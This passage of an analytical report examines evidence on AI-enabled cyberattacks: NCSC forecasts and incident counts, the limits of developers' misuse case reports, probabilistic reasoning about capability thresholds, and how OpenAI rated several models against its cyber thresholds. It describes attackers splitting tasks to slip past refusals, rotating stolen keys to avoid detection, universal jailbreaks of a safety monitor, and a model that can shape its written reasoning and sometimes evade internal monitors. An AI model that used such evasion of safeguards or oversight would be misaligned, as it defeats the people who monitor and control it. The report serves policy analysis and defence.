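None of these records includes the total number of attempted attacks, with and without AI, which is the denominator needed for a risk model. The survey comes closest to a fair sample of possible victims, but few of those surveyed could tell whether the attacker had used a model.

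### What the NCSC expects by 2028

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* assesses the threat up to 2028. It combines classified intelligence with information from industry, academic work and public sources. It can therefore cover attacks that no company has disclosed, but outsiders cannot check the classified evidence.

The NCSC uses a standard British intelligence scale that assigns a numerical range to each term of probability. "Highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90%, "almost certain" means 95% or more, and "realistic possibility" means a little under even odds. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* reports that Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, said in June 2026 that attackers were "highly likely" to use AI by 2028 against known flaws in old technology within critical national infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's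 *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that the agency's annual review in November used the same term for the chance that criminals would use AI-powered malware against power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028.

Both forecasts are about the use of models, and a single attack could make either of them true. Neither requires a very capable model. The Equifax intruders attacked a known flaw in an old system in 2017, and a model well below High could help with that kind of attack. Someone can therefore agree with the NCSC about 2028 and still doubt that any model has crossed a developer's threshold.

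The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, forecasts that AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. This is close to the throughput uplift that Rodriguez and colleagues describe. However, according to *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), by the British technology trade association techUK, the NCSC saw attackers use AI in real incidents but never saw it make a new kind of attack possible. This is evidence against AI having met the novel-strategies criterion for OpenAI's Critical level, at least for the models attackers had in the year to August 2026. It is not evidence against those models having reached High, which does not require a new kind of attack.

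Horne also warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in the number of incidents within months. "Real prospect" is not a term on the yardstick. It sounds like "realistic possibility", but nobody outside the NCSC can tell whether he meant 40% or 80%.

The NCSC's review also considers a pessimistic scenario for 2028. According to Новини.LIVE's *Росія та Китай посилять кібератаки за допомогою ШІ до 2028 року*, in this scenario powerful AI tools reach inexperienced attackers as well as state groups, and attacks become far more numerous and complex. Google DeepMind's enablement level was written to prevent a situation much like this. The article also says that, for now, the people directing AI-assisted operations remain important to them.

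### Whether attacks have increased

If attackers can get a model that removes a major bottleneck, attacks should become more frequent or more successful. In the earlier example of criminals extorting manufacturers, AI raised the number of successful attacks from 10 to 24 a year, a factor of 2.4. Even an effect that large is hard to detect in national counts, because they change by as much for other reasons.

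The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports that the number fell to 80 in the year to August 2026. Incidents that needed the agency's support fell from 429 to 337, while the reports it received rose from 1,727 to 1,831.

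The count of the worst incidents fell by about 60% in the year that models first completed UK AISI's simulated networks. A fall that steep could come from better defences, a change in how the NCSC classifies incidents, or a few criminal groups breaking up, so it does not show that AI made Britain safer. Likewise, the rise in the previous year does not show that AI was driving attacks.

The government's survey of businesses shows a steadier trend. According to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*, 43% had noticed a breach or attack in 2025–26, about the same as a year earlier, and the share hit by ransomware had fallen from 3% to 1%. A firm that received one phishing email counts the same as a firm that received a thousand, so AI could multiply the volume of phishing without changing the 43%. The fall in ransomware is harder to reconcile with a large AI effect, since a victim is unlikely to overlook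 a ransom demand.

Losses are an even noisier measure, because one major incident unrelated to AI at a large retailer could raise a whole year's total. Losses could also grow while the share of firms hit by ransomware fell, if criminals turned to richer victims.

A shorter gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its first exploitation would be a more specific sign, because models have been shown to write exploits well. In May 2025, the NCSC said this gap had already shrunk to days and that AI would "almost certainly" reduce it further. But that was almost a year before any model finished UK AISI's first full network attack, so much of the shortening must have had other causes. Criminals share exploits quickly, and researchers often publish working examples. Even in 2017, somebody was scanning Equifax for the Struts flaw two days after the public warning. A gap of a few days also cannot shrink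 by much, and a cut from four days to two could matter a great deal to a hospital while barely changing an annual average.

The number of vulnerabilities discovered has clearly risen. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that, according to Horne, large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in one update, and the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in a month. Officials take this as evidence that AI is changing cyber security, although experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

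These counts, which come from defenders, are some of the better aggregate evidence about capability. If models are finding flaws on that scale, they meet at least the discovery half of OpenAI's High clause on vulnerabilities. The counts do not establish how many of the flaws a model found without help, or how many an attacker could use. They also make exploitation rates harder to interpret. If the number of known flaws rises from 10,000 to 30,000 and the number that attackers exploit rises from 100 to 150, the share exploited halves even though attackers are exploiting more flaws.

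Flat attack figures therefore have several possible explanations. Perhaps no model has crossed a threshold, or one has but its safeguards kept most criminals from using it. Attackers may be slow to change methods that still work, or defenders may have used the same models to fix enough flaws to cancel the effect. But the figures are evidence that criminals are not yet widely using a model that makes serious attacks on British firms many times easier.

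In January 2024, the NCSC said AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. Its count of the worst incidents has since more than doubled and then fallen below where it started. The forecast is hard to judge from this count. It could still be right, because it concerned what AI would add, and the total might have fallen further without AI.

The NCSC's count also ended in August 2026, before OpenAI's Astra models reached customers. The agency has since reported a marked rise in attacks using agentic frameworks, which began in September. The count will also be missing some intrusions from that summer, because those in Mandiant's espionage cases went unnoticed for a median of 122 days.

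## What case reports cannot establish

A misuse case becomes public only if somebody notices the attack, connects it to an AI model and decides to publish what they found. The company that publishes usually saw only part of the attack and has its own reasons for describing it. Readers have to allow for these limitations when they use case reports to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

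### How attacks drop out of the record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages between an AI incident and its entry in a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, and the report has to be picked up for the database and accepted as relevant. Because losses compound across the stages, fewer than 5% of incidents would reach the database if 60% got through each stage.

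The attacks missing from the published record also differ from those in it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds misuse through its detection tools, enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. These methods probably catch heavy users more often than careful ones. Sustained activity exposed the GTG-1002 spies, and a group that spread the same work over many stolen accounts might have escaped detection. Anthropic then publishes the most notable of the cases it finds. The record therefore omits some of the most skilled attackers, who evade detection, and most of the ordinary ones, whose cases are not published. Readers cannot correct for both omissions by assuming that actual misuse is worse, or better, than the published cases suggest.

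Ordinary security companies are also selective about the cases they report. *A tale of two cybers* (2020), a study of their public reporting, found that they track only some threats and publish on "a subset of the subset". Their reports favour advanced attacks on prominent victims over attacks on civil society groups, which cannot afford expensive protection.

Selection matters less for a capability threshold than for a survey of crime, however, because a threshold concerns what a model can do, and even one unusual case can show that if it is genuine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states without reservation that criminal groups and state-associated attackers are using general-purpose AI, which examples are enough to establish. It also warns that systematic data on the prevalence of AI-generated scams and fraud remain limited, and estimating prevalence requires a fair sample.

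A few successes don't show how reliably a model succeeds, because nobody publishes the number of attempts. If a developer discloses ten cases in which attackers got past its safeguards, there may have been 20 attempts or 20,000. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, notes that people seldom report safety controls that hold. For 390 of 487 records, its sources contain no information on how the controls performed.

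Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much AI is used and how much harm each use causes. They suggest estimating use and harm per use separately and comparing trends, because a constant bias distorts a trend less than a total. They recommend giving no answer if plausible estimates differ by more than a factor of a hundred.

The biases in misuse records have probably changed over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that Anthropic's figures for banned accounts reflect its investment in detection. It also predicts that databases built on news coverage will miss more incidents as AI becomes routine. Bans could therefore rise and recorded incidents fall while the amount of misuse stayed the same.

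### Models that nobody is watching

Case reports miss the misuse of open-weight models that attackers run privately. This gap will matter more as those models improve, because an attacker who fears detection has a strong reason to accept a slightly weaker model in return for privacy.

Investigators can sometimes find evidence of model use on the victim's side, as with the LAMEHUG malware, which contacted an open-weight model from the victim's computer. But if the attackers had used the same model on their own machines to write the malware, the file might have contained no sign of the model's use.

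Developers can also misread activity on their own services when attackers use stolen keys. According to Anthropic, the French-speaking hacktivist built a tool that rotated stolen keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

Even attackers may not know which model they are using. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. If police found messages on a criminal's computer boasting that Claude had written his exploit, he could sincerely believe that and be mistaken.

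### Claims that outsiders cannot check

The dispute over GTG-1002 was partly about missing technical traces, which Anthropic has since begun to publish for other cases. Maier (2026), in *AI in the Crosshairs*, a blog post on Anthropic's September 2026 report, welcomes this change but notes that the company released no full logs or transcripts and that nobody outside it reviewed the report before publication. Maier also argues that Anthropic can no longer observe an operation once it goes live. This objection is fair when an attacker takes finished malware away to use elsewhere, but weaker when Claude itself runs commands inside a victim's network, because Anthropic can then see the commands and their results.

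Victims and other security companies can usually confirm only that the intrusion happened, as Microsoft did for the hotel Wi-Fi attacks. A genuine file can also mislead people. PromptLock, for example, was real software, but no criminal had made it.

AI developers also have a commercial interest in how readers see these cases. *A tale of two cybers* concludes that threat reporting by security companies serves "as much as advertising as intelligence". A developer's interests are more mixed, because an alarming case advertises the power of its model and the skill of its investigators but also shows that its safeguards failed. Maier reads Anthropic's statement that none of the cyber cases involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, as partly a defence of its products, though the statement could still be true.

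A developer's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt how it chose and described its cases than to doubt that the attacks happened. A developer that invented an attack would have to deceive the authorities and companies it says it notified. It could much more easily describe an operation as "autonomous" when a sceptic would call it "automated".

The best defence of these reports is that they are useful. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* argues that AI companies' disclosures give security managers intelligence they can act on, and that too many organisations ignore it. Research on conventional threat reports offers some support for this. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) found that public research from leading security companies contributed 29.6 percentage points of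 coverage as a defender's first source. Without it, the best first choice was the US government's computer emergency team, at 27.8%.

A report can be useful to defenders and still be poor evidence about a model's capability. A list of malicious addresses protects a network just as well even if the company that published it exaggerated the model's role.

### Reports about last season's models

Some of the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report were about nine months old when the public read them, and the attackers had started even earlier.

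Threat intelligence specialists measure this kind of delay for ordinary attacks. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) defines timeliness as the time between discovering a threat and publishing its indicators, and calls it critical for defence. Defenders need the indicators while the attacker is still using the same addresses and files.

Delay also limits what a case report can establish about current capability. After nine months, attackers may be able to download a model about as capable as the one in the report, given the lag of 4 to 7 months that UK AISI measured for open-weight models. The developer has probably released a better model by then. A report that places the old model just below a threshold is a reason to worry about its successor, but it does not measure the successor's capability.

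Some delay in publishing a case is useful because investigators need time to identify victims, warn them and check facts. Anthropic had to correct its figure for the speed of GTG-1002's requests even after two months' work. The developer can act on a case long before publishing it, so delay mainly affects regulators, rival developers and independent researchers, who cannot reconsider their estimates until they hear of the case.

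### Dividing the credit between attacker and model

Even an honest, prompt and complete report of a misuse case would not show what the attacker could have done without the model. The report therefore cannot establish uplift, which is the difference between what an attacker can do with the model and without it.

Anthropic's account of the hacktivist's attacks could be the same whether Claude made a small difference or a large one. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Claude added two of those 14 if the hacktivist would have broken into 12 without it, but 12 if the hacktivist would have managed only two.

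Sometimes credit for an attack cannot be divided between the attacker and the model, even in principle. If neither the hacktivist nor Claude could have broken into any of the 14 targets alone, removing either would have prevented all 14 break-ins. By that measure each contributed 14, which adds up to 28. The share of the work a model did, even 80 or 90%, is therefore not an estimate of uplift. A free tool might have been able to do all of that work, and a model that did only 5% might have supplied the one step that the attacker could not manage.

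Experts can estimate what would have happened without the model, and they often do so without saying they are estimating. Anthropic writes that several of the attackers it describes ran campaigns that a year earlier "would have required many skilled operators and specialist knowledge". Jackson and colleagues describe the man who extorted 17 organisations as having limited technical skills, and take the case as a sign that AI has lowered the expertise an attacker needs. Both judgements are plausible, but nobody observed the same people attempting these attacks without a model.

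A developer's own records are little help in judging what users could do without the model. In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, Guru and colleagues had Claude grade users' technical sophistication from their prompts and tool use, but those users already had Claude's help.

A before-and-after comparison is the nearest substitute for a controlled experiment. If a gang that used to break into two companies a month breaks into ten after it adopts a model, the model is an obvious possible cause, but the gang may also have recruited someone, bought better tools or become more skilled. Controlled experiments could separate these causes, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) finds that existing studies of harmful uplift have samples that are too small and often lack a control group.

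How much a case report needs a comparison with other tools depends on the wording of the threshold. Amazon's critical cyber threshold, as Jackson and colleagues quote it, requires "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" for a moderately skilled attacker. No misuse case can show that a model meets this threshold unless someone estimates how the attacker would have done with those tools. OpenAI's High clause on vulnerabilities covers models that automate their discovery and exploitation, so a case could show that a model meets most of it without any comparison.

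### The least that a success proves

A well-documented success establishes a minimum for what the attacker, the model and their other tools could do together against that target, at least once. Later failures by other attackers cannot lower this minimum, and the model's real ability may be far higher.

That minimum applies to the people, tools and models combined, though, and more of it can be credited to the model when the others contributed less. The GTG-10007 group left Claude searching for flaws while its members were away, so that case reveals a good deal about Claude, although the group built the workflow and supplied the test equipment. The most serious Russian compromises reveal much less because a person directed every step. The hacktivist also used several other models to check findings, so Claude did only part of the automated work in that campaign.

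A case report can show a minimum level of capability, but not how reliably an attack succeeds. A developer can conclude that the attacker and the model together sometimes succeeded, but a bank that wants to know its own chances of being breached needs the success rate against banks with similar defences.

### How far one report should move an estimate

Suppose an analyst believes there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, then reads about a serious attack that used the model. How much the analyst should change that estimate depends on how likely such a report would have been if the model had not crossed the threshold.

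Suppose a model that has crossed the threshold has a 40% chance of being the subject of such a report, and a model that has not crossed it has a 10% chance. If 300 of 1,000 similar models have crossed the threshold, 120 of them would be expected to have a report, along with 70 of the other 700. A report would therefore raise the probability that a model has crossed the threshold from 30% to 63% (120 of 190).

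Now suppose the attackers were skilled professionals who could probably have done the same with a weaker model. The chance of a report might then be about 31% for a model that has not crossed the threshold, and only 1.3 times as high for one that has. The 700 models below the threshold would now lead to about 217 reports, and the analyst's estimate would rise only from 30% to 36%. The attack may be just as damaging and the report just as accurate, but the attackers' skill explains the attack nearly as well as the model's ability does.

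Ten weak reports of the second kind would raise the estimate to 86% if they were independent of each other, but such reports rarely are. If the same developer wrote all ten and tends to overstate its model's role, or if all ten describe experienced attackers, one alternative explanation accounts for the whole set. An eleventh similar report would then add very little evidence. A single report about a proven beginner might add more, because it would rule out the attacker's experience as an explanation.

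### What silence shows

The absence of reports is usually even weaker evidence than a report. Suppose attackers use a model in five serious attacks, and each has an independent 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that none becomes public is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the most likely result is no public reports.

The same analyst can apply this figure by assuming that a model past the threshold would lead to five such attacks and a model below it would lead to none. If no attacks become public, the estimate should then fall from 30% to about 20%. If each attack had a 50% chance of becoming public, all five would stay hidden only 3% of the time, so the absence of public cases would lower the estimate to about 1%.

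A developer might also restrict a dangerous model so tightly that no criminal ever gets to use it. An absence of reported attacks would then be just as likely whether or not the model had crossed the threshold, so the analyst's estimate should stay at 30%. Anthropic's finding of no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos is good news about misuse, but for this reason it is hardly evidence that the models lack dangerous abilities.

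It is also unclear how much misuse developers detect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were production incidents, which affected users have a reason to report. Attackers have no reason to report their own misuse, so a developer may never learn what its monitors missed.

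### Five ways to make cases more informative

The first four of the five remedies in the table would improve the evidence in a case, and the fifth would change what a developer has to do in response.

| Remedy | What it would improve | Main cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum content for reports | Matching a case with a model version and its test results | Staff time, and hints for attackers | Selection, and reliance on the developer's word |
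| Outside access to logs | Checks on the developer's account | Privacy of users and victims | Attacks the developer never detected |
| Indicators of compromise | Confirmation that the attack happened | Warns attackers what to replace | What the model contributed |
| Sharing among developers | Estimates of the number of attackers | Rivals exchange data about customers | Open-weight models run privately |
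| Triggers for re-testing | A measurement in place of an inference | Tests after false alarms | Attacks that nobody reports |

#### Minimum content

Existing templates for AI incidents collect different information. Sidhu and colleagues find that the European Commission's template mainly collects product identifiers and software versions. The OECD's collects more about how people were using the system and how autonomous it was. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, proposes collecting detailed technical documentation and including near misses. *FLARE-AI* (2026) checks whether each form has fields for the system involved, how the reporter found the problem and what evidence exists, such as server logs.

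A useful misuse report would need to include the exact model version, an outline of the logs, the decisions people made and how long they spent on them, and the attempts that failed. None of this requires new research, since a developer that has investigated a case should already have much of the information. Readers could use the model version to compare a theft with UK AISI's test results for the same model. They could use the failed attempts to calculate a success rate for that campaign, though not for attackers in general.

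Companies now decide for themselves how much to include in public accounts of misuse. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* noted that Anthropic regularly published detailed misuse reports, but found no information on any framework at the company for reporting serious incidents. If a company published which requests failed and which succeeded, other attackers would learn which approaches work. The company could instead give the full list to regulators and publish only totals.

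#### Access to logs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. It notes that voluntary databases usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The paper's framework is mainly for agents that fail at a task or cause harm by mistake, while in a misuse case the agent often does what its user wants. The same records would still help in misuse cases, and might show, for instance, whether Claude or the hacktivist found the WordPress flaw.

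Investigators could also use logs to partly test for uplift, by rebuilding the target and giving the recorded tasks to an older model or a free open-weight one. If the substitute did just as well, the newer model probably added little. If it failed, the case for uplift would be stronger, though a human attacker might have found another way to do the tasks.

Privacy is the main obstacle to releasing the logs of an attack. They may contain victims' stolen records and, if the attacker used a stolen key, requests from its legitimate owner. Removing names is not always enough because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, attackers can sometimes recover identities from pseudonymised data. A small group of vetted investigators could examine the logs on the developer's premises, but the public would then have to trust them.

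#### Indicators of compromise

The quality of indicators depends on the people who compile them. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017), a study of organisations that exchange threat intelligence, proposes judging an indicator by whether it is correct, how much it helps to identify an attack and whether it adds anything new. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019) measured a broad range of commercial and public feeds and found significant limitations.

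A second company's failure to find the indicators listed in a report is also weak evidence against that report. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors' indicators for 22 hacking groups that both claimed to track. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators overlapped. A company that searches its records for the indicators in an Anthropic report and finds none may have been watching other parts of the same group's activity.

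Publication also alerts the attackers. US officials have defended this as a way to "impose cost", since attackers must then replace their tools and infrastructure. *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, by Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, examines this claim by comparing attackers' behaviour before and after publication. Replacing tools may be getting easier for groups like GTG-20006, whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it.

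#### Sharing among developers

An attacker who uses three companies' models may look unimportant to each company. If the companies shared their records, they could reconstruct the whole campaign. They could also estimate how many attackers none of them has detected, using capture-recapture, a method epidemiologists use to estimate missed cases.

Suppose one developer has identified 60 attackers and another 40, and 8 appear on both lists. The second developer has identified 8 of the first one's 60, or about 13%. If it identifies the same share of all attackers, its 40 are about 13% of the total, so the total is about 300. Together, the two developers have identified 92 of them. The true total is probably higher, because both developers are likely to catch the same careless people.

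To make the comparison, rivals would have to match users across their services, which means exchanging personal data about people who may be innocent. Companies may also use more shared information than they contribute. *Beyond Free Riding* warns that counting contributions does not solve this, because a member can supply many indicators that are useless or that everyone already has.

#### Triggers fixed in advance

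Jackson and colleagues write that many cyber thresholds are "weakly connected to empirical evidence". A developer could create a connection by committing to re-test its models after certain kinds of cases. The trigger might be a credible account of any company's model completing an intrusion in which a person chose only the target. The developer would then have a fixed number of weeks to test its own best model on a comparable task with the safeguards removed. The European Code of Practice already requires signatories to reconsider their frameworks after some incidents, but it does not specify such a test.

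This arrangement avoids most of the problem of dividing credit, because nobody has to decide from the case alone whether the model has crossed the threshold. A report that raises the estimate only from 30% to 36% may justify an inexpensive test, though not withdrawing the model. Running a model through an existing range costs little, as the Zero Energy tests showed, but building a suitable range can take months, so the developer would need to have one ready before the case occurred.

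Most triggered tests would probably show that the model was still below the threshold, and staff might come to treat them as a formality. The developer could also argue that an account was not credible, or that the person had done slightly more than choose the target. An outside body could decide whether the conditions had been met, though more slowly. Even then, an attack that stayed secret would not trigger a test, so the developer would still have to test its models on a regular schedule.

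## How developers decided that a model had crossed a threshold

In November 2025, OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was very capable in cybersecurity but had not reached its High threshold. It expected a model to do so soon. Twelve months later, it had rated four models Critical. OpenAI explained most of its ratings in system cards, which report a model's tests and risks at release. It based the ratings on tests, and used past attacks mainly to choose what to test and to improve its safeguards.

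### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

OpenAI had set pass marks, which it calls canary thresholds, on three tests: professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, a benchmark of flaws in web applications called CVE-Bench, and OpenAI's own cyber range. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considers passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because the tests are easier than real operations in several ways. For instance, the range has no defenders who might notice the model and stop it.

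OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach the High threshold because it did not operate consistently enough. On CVE-Bench, which tests consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, up from 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts in 102, which could easily be chance. The improvement was clearer on the cyber range, from 8 of 15 scenarios to 12, although a model needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass a scenario.

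Outside testing by Irregular gave mixed results. GPT-5.3-Codex was better than GPT-5.2-Codex at simulated network attacks (86% against 68%) but no better at finding and exploiting flaws (72% against 75%). It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. This result would have counted heavily against a High rating if OpenAI had required proof that the model could automate whole operations.

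#### "Cannot rule out" as a standard

Acting on a danger that a developer cannot rule out makes sense when failing to act on a real danger would do much more harm than acting on a false one. Suppose that restricting a harmless model does 1 unit of harm to the developer and its customers, while failing to restrict a dangerous model does 20 units of harm to the world. Restricting the model then does less harm on average whenever the chance that it is dangerous is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. OpenAI gives no such probability in the card, so readers cannot tell whether it thought GPT-5.3-Codex was 10% or 70% likely to be High.

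The standard also becomes easier to meet as tests age. Once most new models pass a test, developers can no longer use it to show that any of them is below the threshold. A developer that does not replace its tests will then treat every new model as dangerous, whatever the model can do.

A precautionary rating is weak evidence about capability, and people who repeat the rating often omit that it was precautionary. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". In the model's system card, OpenAI said it could not be certain that the model had reached that level.

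#### What OpenAI took from past attacks

To help choose the three tests, OpenAI analysed "prior cybersecurity incidents involving severe harm". It concluded that each incident had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It then matched each skill with a test.

OpenAI does not name the incidents in the card or say whether AI played a part in any of them. It probably used "severe" more loosely here than in the framework, because it is hard to think of a past cyberattack that did as much damage as the framework's definition of severe harm requires.

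Most public misuse cases would have been little help in deciding the rating. OpenAI's threat model covers sustained campaigns that could cause national or global damage, and it excludes "phishing, credential harvesting, basic malware, and opportunistic ransomware" as conventional abuse. Much of the activity on the 832 accounts Anthropic banned would fall into that category.

OpenAI says one remaining risk is that an attacker could split a complex campaign into harmless-looking steps, and calls this risk "under-studied". The GTG-1002 spies had done this with Claude, and Anthropic had described it publicly in November 2025. The case is relevant to the safeguards, but OpenAI does not cite it. OpenAI did test the model's refusals on scenarios based on ATT&CK, so records of past attacks informed the safeguards indirectly.

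#### Access and internal use

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex reduced the risk sufficiently. These safeguards included refusals, a monitor that read conversations, and penalties for suspicious accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme for vetted security professionals on the same day. Ordinary logged-in users also got the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, and OpenAI asked for proof of identity only from those who often used the riskier abilities.

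Testers had spent 1,375 hours on the monitor and found six universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work on many different forbidden requests. UK AISI developed another in about ten hours. This jailbreak got forbidden help on about 78% of a set of test requests, with up to 200 attempts per request. OpenAI released the model and promised to fix the gaps, arguing that it would still detect and ban people who got past one layer.

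The monitor also raised many false alarms. In a set of deliberately difficult cases, only 24% of the model responses it flagged were risky. OpenAI accepted false alarms to miss fewer attackers, but warned that sorting through them could delay finding a real attacker.

OpenAI also used the card to narrow a commitment. The Preparedness Framework appeared to require safeguards for any large-scale internal use of a High cyber model. OpenAI called this wording ambiguous and said it had meant only High models that can also work alone for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust test for this additional ability and relied on substitutes. It had found no sign that GPT-5.3-Codex was inclined to act against the company, but said its internal monitoring, which reviewed activity after the fact, would not be an adequate safeguard by itself.

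### Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI found on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, based on a few days of tests and on expert assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that this finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) said that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities" during testing.

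OpenAI responded to the preliminary finding by monitoring all use of Astra with tools, in addition to the controls and pauses it announced that day. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it pages staff, who must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

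On 1 September OpenAI went from saying it "cannot rule out" that a model had crossed the threshold to saying "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". The main new evidence, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), came from attacks on real products in the company's laboratory. Experts gave the model a goal, the target's source code and common research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

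Astra found flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, and after another 12 hours it worked against the public version. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account and using flaws it had found itself.

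These attacks are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit zero-days without expert guidance. They do not show that it can do this in "many" hardened critical systems, because OpenAI describes only two targets. Irregular's tests add phones, cloud databases and other browsers, but no fully hardened target. Astra also had the source code for OpenAI's two targets, which an outside attacker would often lack for the software that runs a power station or a payment network.

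OpenAI does not say which of the two Critical conditions Astra met. The evidence is mostly about zero-days, since neither laboratory attack continued into a company's network. OpenAI was also cautious about Astra's most impressive score, 100% on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one.

#### Misuse cases and the Critical rating

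OpenAI cites no misuse case as evidence for rating Astra Critical, and the card's threat model doesn't include one. The threat model is built around three hypothetical disasters: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into the financial system. The card lists stolen accounts and work split across several sessions among attackers' methods. This resembles several of Anthropic's cases, but OpenAI doesn't mention those cases.

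OpenAI did use real misuse to test its safeguards. It evaluated its misuse monitor partly on "conversations sourced from our technical investigations team". Such records are well suited to this kind of test because developers only need to check whether a safeguard would have stopped a known attack, and don't have to work out what the attacker could have done without the model.

#### Who may use the abilities

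OpenAI's leadership decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The company released the model broadly on 3 September but at first limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to expand access to these abilities through Daybreak, the successor to its February programme.

Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders, who use it to find flaws, study malware and check patches. Red provides models trained specifically for security work, including developing exploits. Axios reported that leading models had often refused many defenders' requests, and that Blue gave defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails.

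What a user can get from Astra depends heavily on their access tier. In OpenAI's test of writing demonstration exploits, Astra completed 2.4% of requests with standard safeguards and 92% under the Daybreak Blue tier. A stolen Blue account would therefore be much more useful to a thief than an ordinary one. OpenAI requires individual Blue users to turn on stronger account security and keeps other limits in place. In a separate test of advanced cyber work outside the tier's intended scope, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests under Blue.

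OpenAI's tests suggest that the safeguards were stronger than in February. Four outside companies looked for serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria, though OpenAI's own automated searches found new ones, which it then addressed. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate users' work unrelated to cybersecurity.

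Another weakness is that OpenAI's monitors might miss harmful actions that Astra takes on its own. The monitors read Astra's written reasoning, but Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to try. UK AISI concluded that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not directly test whether it could.

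### The November ratings

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical on 5 November and offered it to selected Daybreak Red customers. The evidence reported by CNA, a Singapore news outlet, was that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classed all 81 as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

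Mozilla's classification confirms, from outside OpenAI, that the Firefox flaws were serious. The results go far beyond a few laboratory successes, but whether they cover "many" systems is still debatable. Firefox and Linux are only two products, although Linux runs a large share of the world's servers. The phrases "used the model" and "helped develop" also do not show how much people contributed, which matters because the Critical definition requires the model to work without human intervention.

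At the launch, OpenAI said it was seeing more attempts to misuse AI, including by malicious hackers. CNA's report presents these attempts as a reason to give defenders better tools and does not list them among the evidence for the rating.

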